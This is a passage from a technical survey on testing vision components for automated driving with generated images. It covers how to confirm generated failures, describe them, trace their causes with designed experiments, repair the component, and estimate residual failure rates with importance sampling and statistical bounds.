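Testers can combine these checks into one procedure, starting with those that take the least effort. Based on the results, they accept the failure as real, reject it, or hold it until there is more evidence.

1. Show the input to two people without telling them the assumed answer. Reject the input if neither recognises it. If only one does, hold it and ask a domain expert.
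2. Compare their answers with the assumed one. If both give the same different answer, correct the label and score the component again. Reject the failure if the component turns out to be right. If the two people give different answers, hold it.
3. Compare the scene with the ODD. Reject the failure if the scene is clearly outside, but tell the people who maintain the ODD if the scene seems likely to occur in service. Hold it if the ODD is unclear.
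4. Generate or edit some ordinary scenes in the same way. If the component fails on these too, hold the failure, because the generator may be the cause.
5. Search real recordings for similar scenes, and stage the scene if that is safe. Accept the failure if the component also fails on a real input of this kind. Reject it if the component handles enough of them, and otherwise hold it.

How many real inputs are enough depends on how often the condition causes a failure. If it does so in a share $q$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent real inputs show no failure is

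$$(1 - q)^n.$$

If a condition makes the component fail a quarter of the time, testing 11 independent real inputs with that condition brings the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If it makes the component fail 5% of the time, this takes 59 inputs. Ten frames from the same video do not count as ten independent inputs. Rejecting a generated failure usually takes much more evidence than accepting it, because one real failure is enough to accept it.

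Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a road worker in reflective strips in a generated image at dusk. Two people see the worker, the ODD includes dusk and road workers, and the detector finds the worker once the team edits out the strips. The team then finds three real recordings of similar workers, and the detector succeeds on all of them. If the strips cause a miss a quarter of the time, the detector would still succeed on all three 42% of the time, so the team puts the failure on hold. It then drives a car towards a dummy in the same outfit on a closed track at several light levels. If the detector misses the dummy there, the team can accept the failure. If the team has no track, the failure stays on hold, and the next round of data collection should include road workers at dusk.

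## Grouping failures, finding their causes and testing repairs

Suppose a search has left a team with 400 confirmed images in which its pedestrian detector misses someone. To write a requirement, plan data collection or limit the ODD, engineers need a condition that they can state in words and test on new images, such as "partly hidden pedestrians in dark clothes". The 400 images don't come with such a description, and they include no successes for comparison. If 60% of the failures are night scenes, that is evidence of a problem at night only if night scenes make up a smaller share of the images that the detector got right.

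### Clustering and captioning the failures

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal automated the search for such conditions in five steps.

1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails.
2. Group the failures that share a wrong answer and look similar to a pretrained network.
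3. Describe each group with a captioning model, keeping the sentences that fit the group best.
4. Generate new images from the caption and measure the failure rate again.
5. Try the caption's sentences one at a time to see which of them raises the failure rate.

The fourth step tests the caption. A caption $z$ for images of class $y$ describes a failure mode of the classifier $f$ only if

$$\Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid z, y] > \Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid y].$$

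For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the failure rate on flies rose from 0.48% to 4.11% when the prompt specified that the fly was on a flower. The classifier mistook 0.0014% of the plain flies for bees, compared with 0.72% of the flies on flowers, a rate 497 times as high. Wiles and colleagues stopped each count at 20 bee errors, so the ratio could easily be a third too high or too low, but chance cannot explain a difference this large.

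The effect also appeared in images from another generator, DALL·E 2. The classifier labelled none of the 30 plain flies as bees, but nine of the 30 flies on flowers. In photographs from a web search, the count rose only from none to two out of 30, which could be chance. The failure rates apply only to the generated images. The classifier failed more often, 8% of the time, on real flies from ImageNet's test set, probably because the generator tends to produce typical, easy pictures.

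A caption that raises the failure rate may not describe the worst condition. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, the program found that a green background raised the error rate to 0.0032%. When Wiles and colleagues tried snow themselves, the rate reached 0.016%. The plain prompt had probably produced too few images of cats in snow for the program to detect this.

People who interpret the groups by eye face similar problems. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different users form different hypotheses from the same group of images, and even when a description fits most of a group, the model may not do badly on all images that match it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours narrow groups that each contain one failure mode, even if this means splitting a broader group. For example, blond men who are young and blond men with rosy cheeks may need different repairs.

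Describing an object detector's failures requires details of individual objects and their surroundings. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the condition, and the program keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark of known failure modes, GH-ESD produced 102 conditions, 74% of which matched a known mode, and together they covered 90% of the modes. An earlier tool, HiBug2, produced 3,666 combinations of tags, 36% of which matched a known mode, and together they covered 71% of the modes. Tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden" can't express what is hiding the bicycle. A language model judged the matches, so these figures are approximate.

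### Searching along the dimensions of the ODD

The operational design domain (ODD) already lists the conditions that matter to safety engineers. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) starts from that list. It uses CLIP to label every object in an existing test set with attributes such as age, clothing colour and blur, then searches for single attributes or pairs with unusually high error rates. Every result is therefore a condition described in the ODD's terms.

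CLIP's labelling mistakes blur these error rates. Let $C$ mean that CLIP reports a hat and $S$ that the person really wears one. If a share $a$ of CLIP's "hat" labels and a share $b$ of its "no hat" labels are right, the true error rate $p(e \mid S)$ for people in hats is

$$p(e \mid S) = \frac{b\,p(e \mid C) - (1-a)\,p(e \mid \neg C)}{a + b - 1}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the component fails on 30% of the images that CLIP labels "hat" and 4% of the others, with $a = 0.60$ and $b = 0.98$. The corrected failure rate for hats is 48%. People estimate $a$ and $b$ by checking 60 examples of each attribute. The formula assumes that the component fails equally often on the hats that CLIP recognises and those it misses, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true.

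They tried the method on a classifier that had to recognise portraits as "person" and was right 94.4% of the time. The seven weakest groups all involved hats, probably because the classifier was naming the hat instead of its wearer. The correction raised the estimated error rate for women in hats from 38% to 61%, closer to the true 69%, but it raised the estimate for beardless people in hats from 33% to 69%, well above the true 51%. The uncorrected search had ranked pale people in hats as the weakest group, but the correction discarded this result because CLIP labels pale skin so unreliably.

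Clustering gave less useful groups on the same portraits. One method, DOMINO, put 64% of all the errors into its top group and described the group only in general terms. But clustering can find weaknesses outside the ODD's list, and Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that their own method cannot.

They also tested a pedestrian detector on BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes, leaving out very small pedestrians. The weakest of the top five groups made up 14% of the pedestrians, and the detector missed an estimated 22% of that group, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups, but this does not establish that they caused the errors. If people in the recordings wear darker clothes at night, a group with dark clothes will also contain more night scenes, and we cannot tell from its error rate whether the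 clothes or the darkness caused the misses.

### Varying the factors by plan

An image generator can change one attribute of a scene, such as a person's clothes, and keep others, such as the night setting, the same. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a program that uses this to test its own hypotheses about which attributes a vision model relies on. It generates images with and without an attribute, and revises the hypothesis if the model's scores do not differ as expected. The program found that the detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

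The program was less reliable when there were several causes. Li and colleagues built five models that needed two attributes together, and the program found both attributes for four of them. For five other models, either attribute was enough, and the program found both for only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

Varying all the suspected factors in one experiment avoids stopping early. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, borrows this approach from the statistics of designed experiments. The tester lists the factors that the generator controls, generates images according to a plan, and records the component's loss on each image. Analysis of variance then compares the loss between the settings of one factor with the loss within each setting. For $n$ images and a factor with $L$ settings,

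$$F = \frac{\sum_{l} n_l (\bar{\ell}_l - \bar{\ell})^2 / (L-1)}{\sum_{l}\sum_{i} (\ell_{li} - \bar{\ell}_l)^2 / (n-L)},$$

where $\ell_{li}$ is the loss on image $i$ at setting $l$, $n_l$ and $\bar{\ell}_l$ are the number of images and average loss at that setting, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the overall average. If two day images have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and two night images have 0.7 and 0.9, then $F = 0.36/0.02 = 18$. A factor that makes no difference gives a value near 1.

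Sarkar distinguishes two diagnoses because they call for different repairs. If the component does much worse on settings that were rare or absent in training, it lacks coverage, and developers should add varied examples of those settings. If a factor that should not affect the answer changes the loss, the component relies on an irrelevant cue, and developers should add pairs of images that differ only in that factor. If both diagnoses apply, coverage comes first.

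The main test used dSprites, a collection of images of white shapes on black. Sarkar trained a network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, but put all the training squares on the left, the ellipses in the middle and the hearts on the right. The training images also showed only five of the 40 orientations. On balanced images, the audit flagged orientation ($F = 45.9$) as missing coverage and horizontal position ($F = 2.1$) as an irrelevant cue.

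The low $F$ for position shows a weakness of the analysis. A network that judged shape only by position would be right on about a third of the balanced images at every position. Its average loss would hardly vary between positions, so $F$ would be close to 1. The shortcut shows up clearly only in an analysis of shape and position together, but Sarkar analyses one factor at a time. A high $F$ can also mislead. Size had $F = 5.8$ although nobody had planted a bias there, perhaps because small shapes are harder to recognise.

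Adding 3,000 images chosen from the diagnosis raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same number of images drawn from the whole balanced data set did better:

| Added training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Chosen from the diagnosis, with a penalty for relying on position | 75.1% |
| Chosen from the diagnosis, ordinary training | 79.0% |
| Random balanced images | 82.4% |
| Domain randomisation (broad variation of all factors) | 85.1% |

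Sarkar treats the last two rows as ideal references, but a generator that controls every factor can easily produce such images. So in this experiment, the diagnosis explained the failures but did not produce the best training data. All the experiments used dSprites or procedural generators, which draw scenes by fixed rules and can change each factor separately. Diffusion models separate the factors less well, and Sarkar did not test one.

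### Why eight runs are too few for five factors

A plan that tries every combination of five two-setting factors needs $2^5 = 32$ runs. Sarkar proposes eight, with factors $A$, $B$ and $C$ varied freely and the others set by $D = AB$ and $E = AC$, where each setting counts as $+1$ or $-1$. The paper describes this as a resolution IV plan, which would keep the effect of each single factor separate from the effects of pairs. That is a mistake. Multiplying out the rules gives

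$$A = BD = CE,\quad B = AD,\quad C = AE,\quad D = AB,\quad E = AC,$$

so the plan confounds every single factor with at least one pair. By the definitions in JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, this is resolution III.

Suppose a detector has trouble only when it is both night and raining. With made-up losses, the eight runs look like this:

| Run | Night ($A$) | Rain ($B$) | Far away ($C$) | Dark clothes ($D$) | Partly hidden ($E$) | Loss |
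|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | yes | yes | 0.1 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | no | 0.1 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | yes | 0.1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 0.9 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | no | 0.1 |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 0.1 |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | no | 0.1 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| Average loss if yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
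| Average loss if no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |

Dark clothes appear to matter exactly as much as night and rain, although they have no effect. A team that trusted this result would collect images of people in dark coats and leave the real problem unfixed. Generating a thousand images for each run would not help, because both runs with night and rain also have dark clothes.

*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example in which eight runs can separate the effects of single factors from those of pairs, but it has only four factors. For five factors, SPC for Excel (2018) describes a 16-run plan that does the same. The extra eight runs are worthwhile because pairs of factors matter for vision components, as the orange minivans in snow showed.

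The mistake did not affect the dSprites results. According to the paper's supplement, Sarkar ran the audits on 5,000 balanced images for dSprites and 400 for the drawn scenes, not on the eight-run plan. The claim that a few planned images are enough therefore remains untested.

### When the generator changes two things at once

Even a perfect plan gives a false cause if the generator does not follow it. In another experiment, Sarkar used images of coloured shapes drawn in a clean, rough or sketchy style. One version of the generator changed only the style, while the other also made rough shapes 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. With the second version, $F$ for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and $F$ for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester who trusted the factor names would blame style for errors that came partly from size.

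Sarkar presents this as a way to detect a faulty generator, but the fault was visible only by comparison with a perfect generator, which testers seldom have. They can instead measure the other attributes in the images, for example by checking whether the shapes' sizes differ between styles. The same problem occurred when Stable Diffusion added umbrellas to pictures of dogs in the rain, and counting the umbrellas would have exposed it.

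Placebo edits offer another way to check a suspected cause. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested whether a classifier relies on a feature, such as the background, by replacing it and measuring how much the classifier's score changed. Any large edit may change the score, so Alavi also made placebo edits, which replaced a background with another of the same type. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos as causes when it compared edits only with simple pixel changes, but none when it compared them with placebos.

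An edit can also fail to make the intended change. In the same study, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic checks changed the background to the other type. If the classifier's answers had stayed the same, a tester could have concluded that it did not depend on the background, even though most of the edits had not changed the background type.

### Repairing the component

Once engineers know the condition under which a component fails, they can collect real examples of it, generate new ones or give existing ones more weight in training. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Further training on bicycle images raised a detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 without the extra weight and to 33.6 with it.

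In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repaired classifiers with generated images. For a network that judges whether someone is wearing lipstick, they found attributes that were both rare and error-prone, such as red hair. They edited training photographs to add these attributes, and a vision-language model checked the edited images' attributes and labels. After retraining, the number of rare, error-prone attributes fell from 10 to 4, and from 13 to 7 in a similar test on everyday objects.

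Adding images of a rare trait without first checking that it is a weakness can reduce accuracy. Red hair was rare but not a weakness for another network, and adding red-haired images lowered that network's accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 percentage points.

However, Xu and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the weak attributes and to score the repair. A small group can look weak partly by chance, and retraining changes which images a network gets wrong, so such a group will tend to improve even if the repair does nothing. For example, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%. These percentages are consistent with the repaired network getting five more images right out of 103.

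Faulty images can also make a repair harmful. Alavi trained a classifier on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, then retrained it with random backgrounds so that it would stop relying on the background. This raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edited images showed the wrong kind of bird, accuracy on that group was only 63.4%, lower than before retraining. Checking labels is therefore as important for repair as for counting failures.

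### How one repair can worsen other failures

The bird pictures also had a watermark that usually went with one kind of bird. Retraining with random backgrounds lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading, from 97.3% to 93.5%. Alavi explains this with a simple sum, in which the classifier is right if

$$s_{\text{bird}} \pm s_{\text{background}} \pm s_{\text{watermark}} > 0.$$

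Each $s$ is the strength of a cue, with a plus sign if the cue points to the right answer and a minus sign if it points to the wrong one. With made-up strengths of 3 for the bird, 4 for the background and 3.5 for the watermark, the sum is $3 + 4 - 3.5 = 3.5$ when only the watermark misleads, and the classifier is right. After a repair that removes the background's influence, the sum is $3 - 3.5 = -0.5$, and the classifier is wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark, whose strength is unchanged.

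Sarkar found a larger change in a network that labelled the pixels of drawn scenes. The repair included a penalty for representing two images differently when they differed only in an irrelevant factor. It reduced $F$ for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but $F$ rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network used the freed capacity for other cues.

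These values exaggerate the practical harm. The network's average IoU improved from 0.948 to 0.998, so little loss remained. $F$ divides the differences between settings by the variation within them, and it can become very large when both are tiny. The network retrained without the penalty scored slightly higher, but Sarkar gives no $F$ values for it, so the penalty may not be the cause. Engineers should still repeat the audit for every factor after a repair, including those that looked harmless before, and report the loss at each setting alongside $F$.

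### Retesting on images that played no part in the repair

Testing on the images used for repair cannot show that the repair worked, because the network may have learned those images without learning to handle the condition. The dSprites network, for example, scored 100% on its biased training images and 49.9% on balanced ones. New images are a better test, as long as some are real or come from a different generator.

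The images that revealed the failure are not independent evidence that the repair worked, even if nobody trained on them, because the team used the network's results on those images to choose the condition, the repair and perhaps the final version of the network. Alavi's method can give a statistical upper limit on the error rate under the tested kinds of edit, but only with labelled images and human-checked edits that were not used to find the cues.

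A team can prepare for the retest by setting aside test data before the search begins. It should divide the data by scene or recording, so that all edited versions of one photograph stay together. The retest should cover the condition the repair targeted, similar conditions and the rest of the ODD. The team should also run a new search, since the old one looked for weaknesses in the network before it was repaired. If the repaired component fails the retest, the team can use the retest images to diagnose the problem, but it will then need new images to test the next version.

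## Estimating failure rates and what the search has missed

A component that passes its retest will still fail on some inputs. An assurance case has to cover how often it will fail and whether the search missed whole kinds of failure. Counting the failures that a generator produced cannot answer either question, because the search was designed to find failures.

The intersection study by Wang and colleagues shows how far apart the two rates can be. With the second car coming from the south, 21.34% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision, against about 1.45 per million with purely random sensor errors. The ratio is

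$$\frac{0.2134}{1.45 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 147{,}000,$$

so anyone who reported 21% as the crash rate would be wrong by that factor. The lower figure comes from 1,028 collisions, so it is precise to within about 6%, but it applies only to the noise that the researchers assumed.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

If testers know how much more often the generator produces an input than the world does, they can correct for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of input $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its density among the generated tests. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

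$$p_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the $N$ tests $x_i$ come from the generator. Each failure therefore counts by its weight $p/q$. This is called importance weighting, or importance sampling.

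Here is an example with made-up numbers and 1,000 generated images. It assumes that the images within each condition are typical of that condition.

| Condition | Share in service ($p$) | Share of tests ($q$) | Weight ($p/q$) | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.989 | 0.2 | 4.945 | 0 of 200 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 30 of 300 | 1.0 |
| Glare | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 250 of 500 | 0.5 |

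The component failed on 28% of the tests, but the weighted estimate is $1.5/1{,}000 = 0.15\%$. That estimate is fragile, since a single failure in clear weather would have raised it to 0.64%. If the component actually fails on 1% of clear images, its true overall failure rate is more than seven times the estimate, yet 200 tests on clear images would still find no failures 13% of the time.

The method works only if testers can calculate both densities and $q$ is above zero for every failure that $p$ can produce. If the generator never made images of clear weather, for example, the estimate would leave out every failure in clear weather without any warning.

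Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, used a type of generator that meets the first condition. A normalizing flow turns a random vector $u$ into an output $x = T(u)$ through steps that can all be reversed, so its density has an exact formula,

$$q(x) = p_u(u)\,\lvert\det J_T(u)\rvert^{-1},$$

where the determinant measures how much $T$ stretches the space around $u$. They estimated failure rates for three simulated systems and compared them with large random samples. For a racing car, the estimate was about 4% too low. For an F-16 recovering from a dive, it was 61% too low, yet 20 repeated runs agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point.

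The samples in the F-16 test came close to only 59% of the known failures, which could explain the low estimate. An error in the trained flow would also recur in every run. In either case, agreement between runs did not show that the estimate was accurate. A search in the original space did even worse, estimating a failure rate of almost zero.

### Why GANs and diffusion models make this hard

A GAN does not provide a formula for $q(x)$. It also makes every image from a vector of only a few hundred latent numbers, so its images lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and a real photograph almost never lies exactly on that surface. Testers can avoid the problem by working with the latent vectors instead. If $p(z)$ is the normal distribution the GAN usually draws from and $q(z)$ is the distribution used by the search, the weight $p(z)/q(z)$ is easy to calculate.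 This gives the failure rate on images the GAN would ordinarily produce, which may differ from the rate on the road.

With a diffusion model, many different paths of noise can lead to the same image, and its density is a sum over all of them. Zhang, Midgley and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Efficient and Unbiased Sampling from Boltzmann Distributions via Variance-Tuned Diffusion Models*, describe two ways round this. One replaces the random denoising with an equivalent deterministic process whose density has a formula, but evaluating it takes a great deal of computing and the usual shortcuts bring back bias. The other gives a weight to the whole path, since each step is a Gaussian with a known density. The trouble is that a few paths then tend to carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

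$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Adjusting the noise at each step gave an effective sample size of about 80% of the actual one on a small physics problem, but only 3.5% on a real molecule, where 1,000 samples were equivalent to about 35. The method also requires a formula for $p$, at least up to a constant factor. Physics provides one for molecules, and the intersection study assumed one for its sensor errors, but no such formula is known for photographs of streets.

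In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) avoid needing $p$ by treating the diffusion model's own distribution as the distribution of interest.

1. Start with a population of pure noise samples, each with weight 1.
2. At every denoising step, push each sample towards the rare event. Multiply its weight by the probability density of that step without the push, divided by its density with the push.
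3. When a few samples carry most of the weight, copy the heavy ones, drop the light ones and reset the weights to their average.
4. At the end, add up the weights of the samples in which the event occurred and divide by the number of samples.

When the program selects which samples to copy, an extra factor makes those near the event more likely to be chosen, and the final calculation cancels this factor. Both densities in step 2 are Gaussians with the same spread, so computing their ratio takes almost no work.

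They tested this on an emulator of a climate model by estimating the chance of an extremely hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest. For an event with a probability of $1.39 \times 10^{-5}$, the average estimate was 4% too high, and the method needed 1,413 times less computing than random sampling to reach the same precision. For an event with a probability of 0.3%, it needed only nine times less.

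To apply this to a pedestrian detector, testers could define the event as a detection score below some limit and use the detector's gradient for the push. They would learn how often the detector fails on the generator's images. If the generator makes glare half as often as it occurs on the road, that error will carry over to the estimate.

Another safeguard is to mix some ordinary tests into the search. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, pass several simple distributions through one shared normalizing flow and combine the results. They add a penalty for overlap, which pushes these components towards separate groups of failures. During training, they also draw a share $\epsilon$ of the samples from a broad "defensive" distribution $\pi_0$:

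$$\Psi(x) = (1-\epsilon)\,q(x) + \epsilon\,\pi_0(x).$$

If $\pi_0$ is the service distribution $p$, no weight $p/\Psi$ can exceed $1/\epsilon$. For example, if a tenth of the tests are drawn from service conditions, no failure can have a weight above 10. Helal and Elvira drop the defensive part before the final estimate, but a safety team could reasonably keep it.

### What a run without failures shows

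Suppose a component passes $n$ independent tests drawn at random from service conditions. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in $n$ tests can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. They would need about 2.1 million tests without a failure to support a limit of 1.45 per million.

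ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, applies the same reasoning to distance. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), it sets the distance to drive without a hazardous event at $-\ln(\alpha)/A_H$, where $A_H$ is the acceptable rate and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. For an acceptable rate of one event per million kilometres, 95% confidence requires about three million kilometres without an event. The calculation means little unless the routes cover the relevant hazardous scenarios.

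An adaptive search violates both assumptions behind the rule. It selects tests for their difficulty instead of sampling from service conditions, and it uses earlier results to choose each new test, so the tests are not independent. Two million images from a search that has settled in one small region of the latent space may provide no more evidence than a handful of independent tests.

Software engineers face the same problem in fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Some fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and modify them to make new ones. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a particular error then rises as fuzzing continues, and warn that an engineer who relies on the standard estimates of the remaining risk may stop orders of magnitude too early.

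The number of failures repaired is also a poor guide to the remaining risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could use a search to find and fix many such faults with almost no effect on safety, while ordinary driving would tend to reveal the few faults that often cause failures.

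### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI components using a statistical upper bound on their failure probability. A regulator would first set the acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and the range $\varepsilon$ of input changes the component must tolerate, such as a certain amount of glare. The developer would then calculate the bound and receive a certificate if it is no higher than $\delta$. Setting both values in advance stops the developer from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results.

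The calculation uses two existing tools and needs only the component's output scores. RoMA takes one correctly classified image, changes it at random within $\varepsilon$ many times, and records the highest score of any wrong class. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score high enough to cause a failure. The second tool, gRoMA, averages the resulting probabilities $p_i$ over $n$ images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. In its one-sided form, with confidence $1-\alpha$,

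$$P \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Levy and Perl illustrate this with an emergency braking system, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour and 99% confidence. They note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give it. Even if every $p_i$ were zero, the margin alone would have to be at most $10^{-9}$, which takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 10^{-18}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}\ \text{images}.$$

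Random testing would reach the same limit after 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Both figures treat the limit as a probability per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the same limit set per hour could be much stricter.

The normal curve is another weak point, because a probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the mean, where a few thousand samples are too few to check whether the curve fits. In one check, on a language model given text with typing errors, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as $10^{-9}$.

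The bound also depends on which input images are used. gRoMA starts only from correctly classified images, so the bound excludes pedestrians the detector already misses. Levy and Perl concede that random changes may miss a narrow region of failures, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system. Their braking example illustrates the procedure but includes no results from an actual network. For now, the method is better suited to comparing components at failure rates of a few per cent than to certifying a failure rate of one in a billion.

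### Correcting generated results with a few real ones

Testers who can run a small number of real trials have another option. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulations. If $f$ is a simulated result and $Y$ a real one, the simplest version of the estimate is

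$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i),$$

with $N$ extra simulations and $n$ pairs. For example, suppose a detector misses 12% of pedestrians in 10,000 generated scenes. In 400 real scenes it misses 7%, and in generated copies of those scenes it misses 11%. The corrected estimate is $12 + (7 - 11) = 8\%$. Both sets must come from the same distribution of situations, so the results of a search for failures won't do.

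Tests of the method used a robot arm picking up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, in 60 paired trials. For one controller, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and with up to 700 extra simulations the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. In another test the correlation was about zero, and the simulations did not help.

The correction helps only if the differences $Y - f$ vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, then

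$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - f) = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2,$$

which is below $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. The paired street images of Rosenzweig and colleagues had a correlation of 0.40, so with equal variances this simple correction would have been less precise than using the real images alone.

Rare failures are even harder to estimate. If a component fails once in 10,000 scenes, 1,000 real trials will contain no failure about 90% of the time, leaving almost no information about real failures to use in the correction. The pairs also go out of date. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recalibrating learned simulators whenever they change, and checking the types of failure they predict as well as the scores.

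### What the generator cannot make

No weighting can recover a failure that the generator never produces. Suppose a car does 2% of its driving in smoke, where its detector misses half of all pedestrians, and the detector misses 0.1% of them elsewhere. The true miss rate is about 1.1%. If the generator cannot produce smoke, testers will estimate a rate of 0.1%, and generating more images will make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

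The generator is especially likely to miss a component's failures if both learned from the same data. If that data contains no examples of smoke, for instance, the detector will be unprepared for smoke and the generator won't be able to reveal the problem. Testers can reduce this overlap by using a generator trained on other data. They can also look for blind spots by checking whether the generator can reproduce failures from accident reports that weren't used in the search.

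A similar problem arises when an AI agent writes both a robot's program and the predictions used to check it. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) addresses this by deliberately causing faults, such as making the robot drop an object, and counting how often each prediction gives the right verdict. Only predictions that have proved accurate can be used to change the program.

Crude simulators can also miss failures. *SimFusion* (2026) compares a fast, crude driving simulator with a slow, detailed one. The crude one ran more tests but found fewer failures. To look for missed failures, *SimFusion* reruns a sample of the passed tests in the detailed simulator. For example, if 3 out of 300 randomly chosen passes turned out to be failures, about 1% of all passes would be wrong.

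### Planting faults to test the search

Engineers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting known ones. In mutation analysis, they make many small changes to a program and count how many of the resulting faults their tests catch. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of uncaught faults can be used to rank programs by how many real defects remain, though not to estimate how many each program has.

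Testers can plant weaknesses in a trained component by retraining copies so that each fails under one condition. Metzen and colleagues did this with classifiers that mistook certain cars for trucks. If a search finds 15 of 20 planted weaknesses and 12 natural ones, a simple estimate is that it has also found three quarters of the natural ones, so there are about 16 in total and four remain. This assumes that natural weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic because people plant the faults they can think of. Even a search that finds all 20 planted weaknesses could miss up to 14% of faults like them, at 95% confidence.

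Some of the planted weaknesses should involve conditions that the generator may handle badly. If a copy fails on real photographs of smoke and the search doesn't find that failure, the generator is a likely reason the search missed it.

### Deciding when to stop

Most teams stop when the budget runs out or new failures become rare. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a more explicit rule for driving tests in generative simulators. Testing may stop when, over a recent window of runs,

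- coverage of the requested conditions has almost stopped growing,
- almost no new kinds of valid failure have appeared, and
- the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrow.

The share of runs spoiled by the simulator must also be low, and every required condition must be tested. A run counts towards coverage only if it is valid and contains the requested conditions. This matters because 56 of 360 requests in the main experiment were only partly fulfilled.

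The tester chooses the length of the window and all the limits. A window with nothing new may also mean the search is stuck. *STADS* (2018) treats testing like a survey of species and estimates the chance that the next input will show a kind of behaviour not seen before. The standard Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of inputs. If five kinds each appeared once in 10,000 random images, the estimated chance that the next image shows a new kind is about 0.05%. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) uses this type of estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug. The estimate requires independent random inputs and does not cover inputs outside the generator's range.

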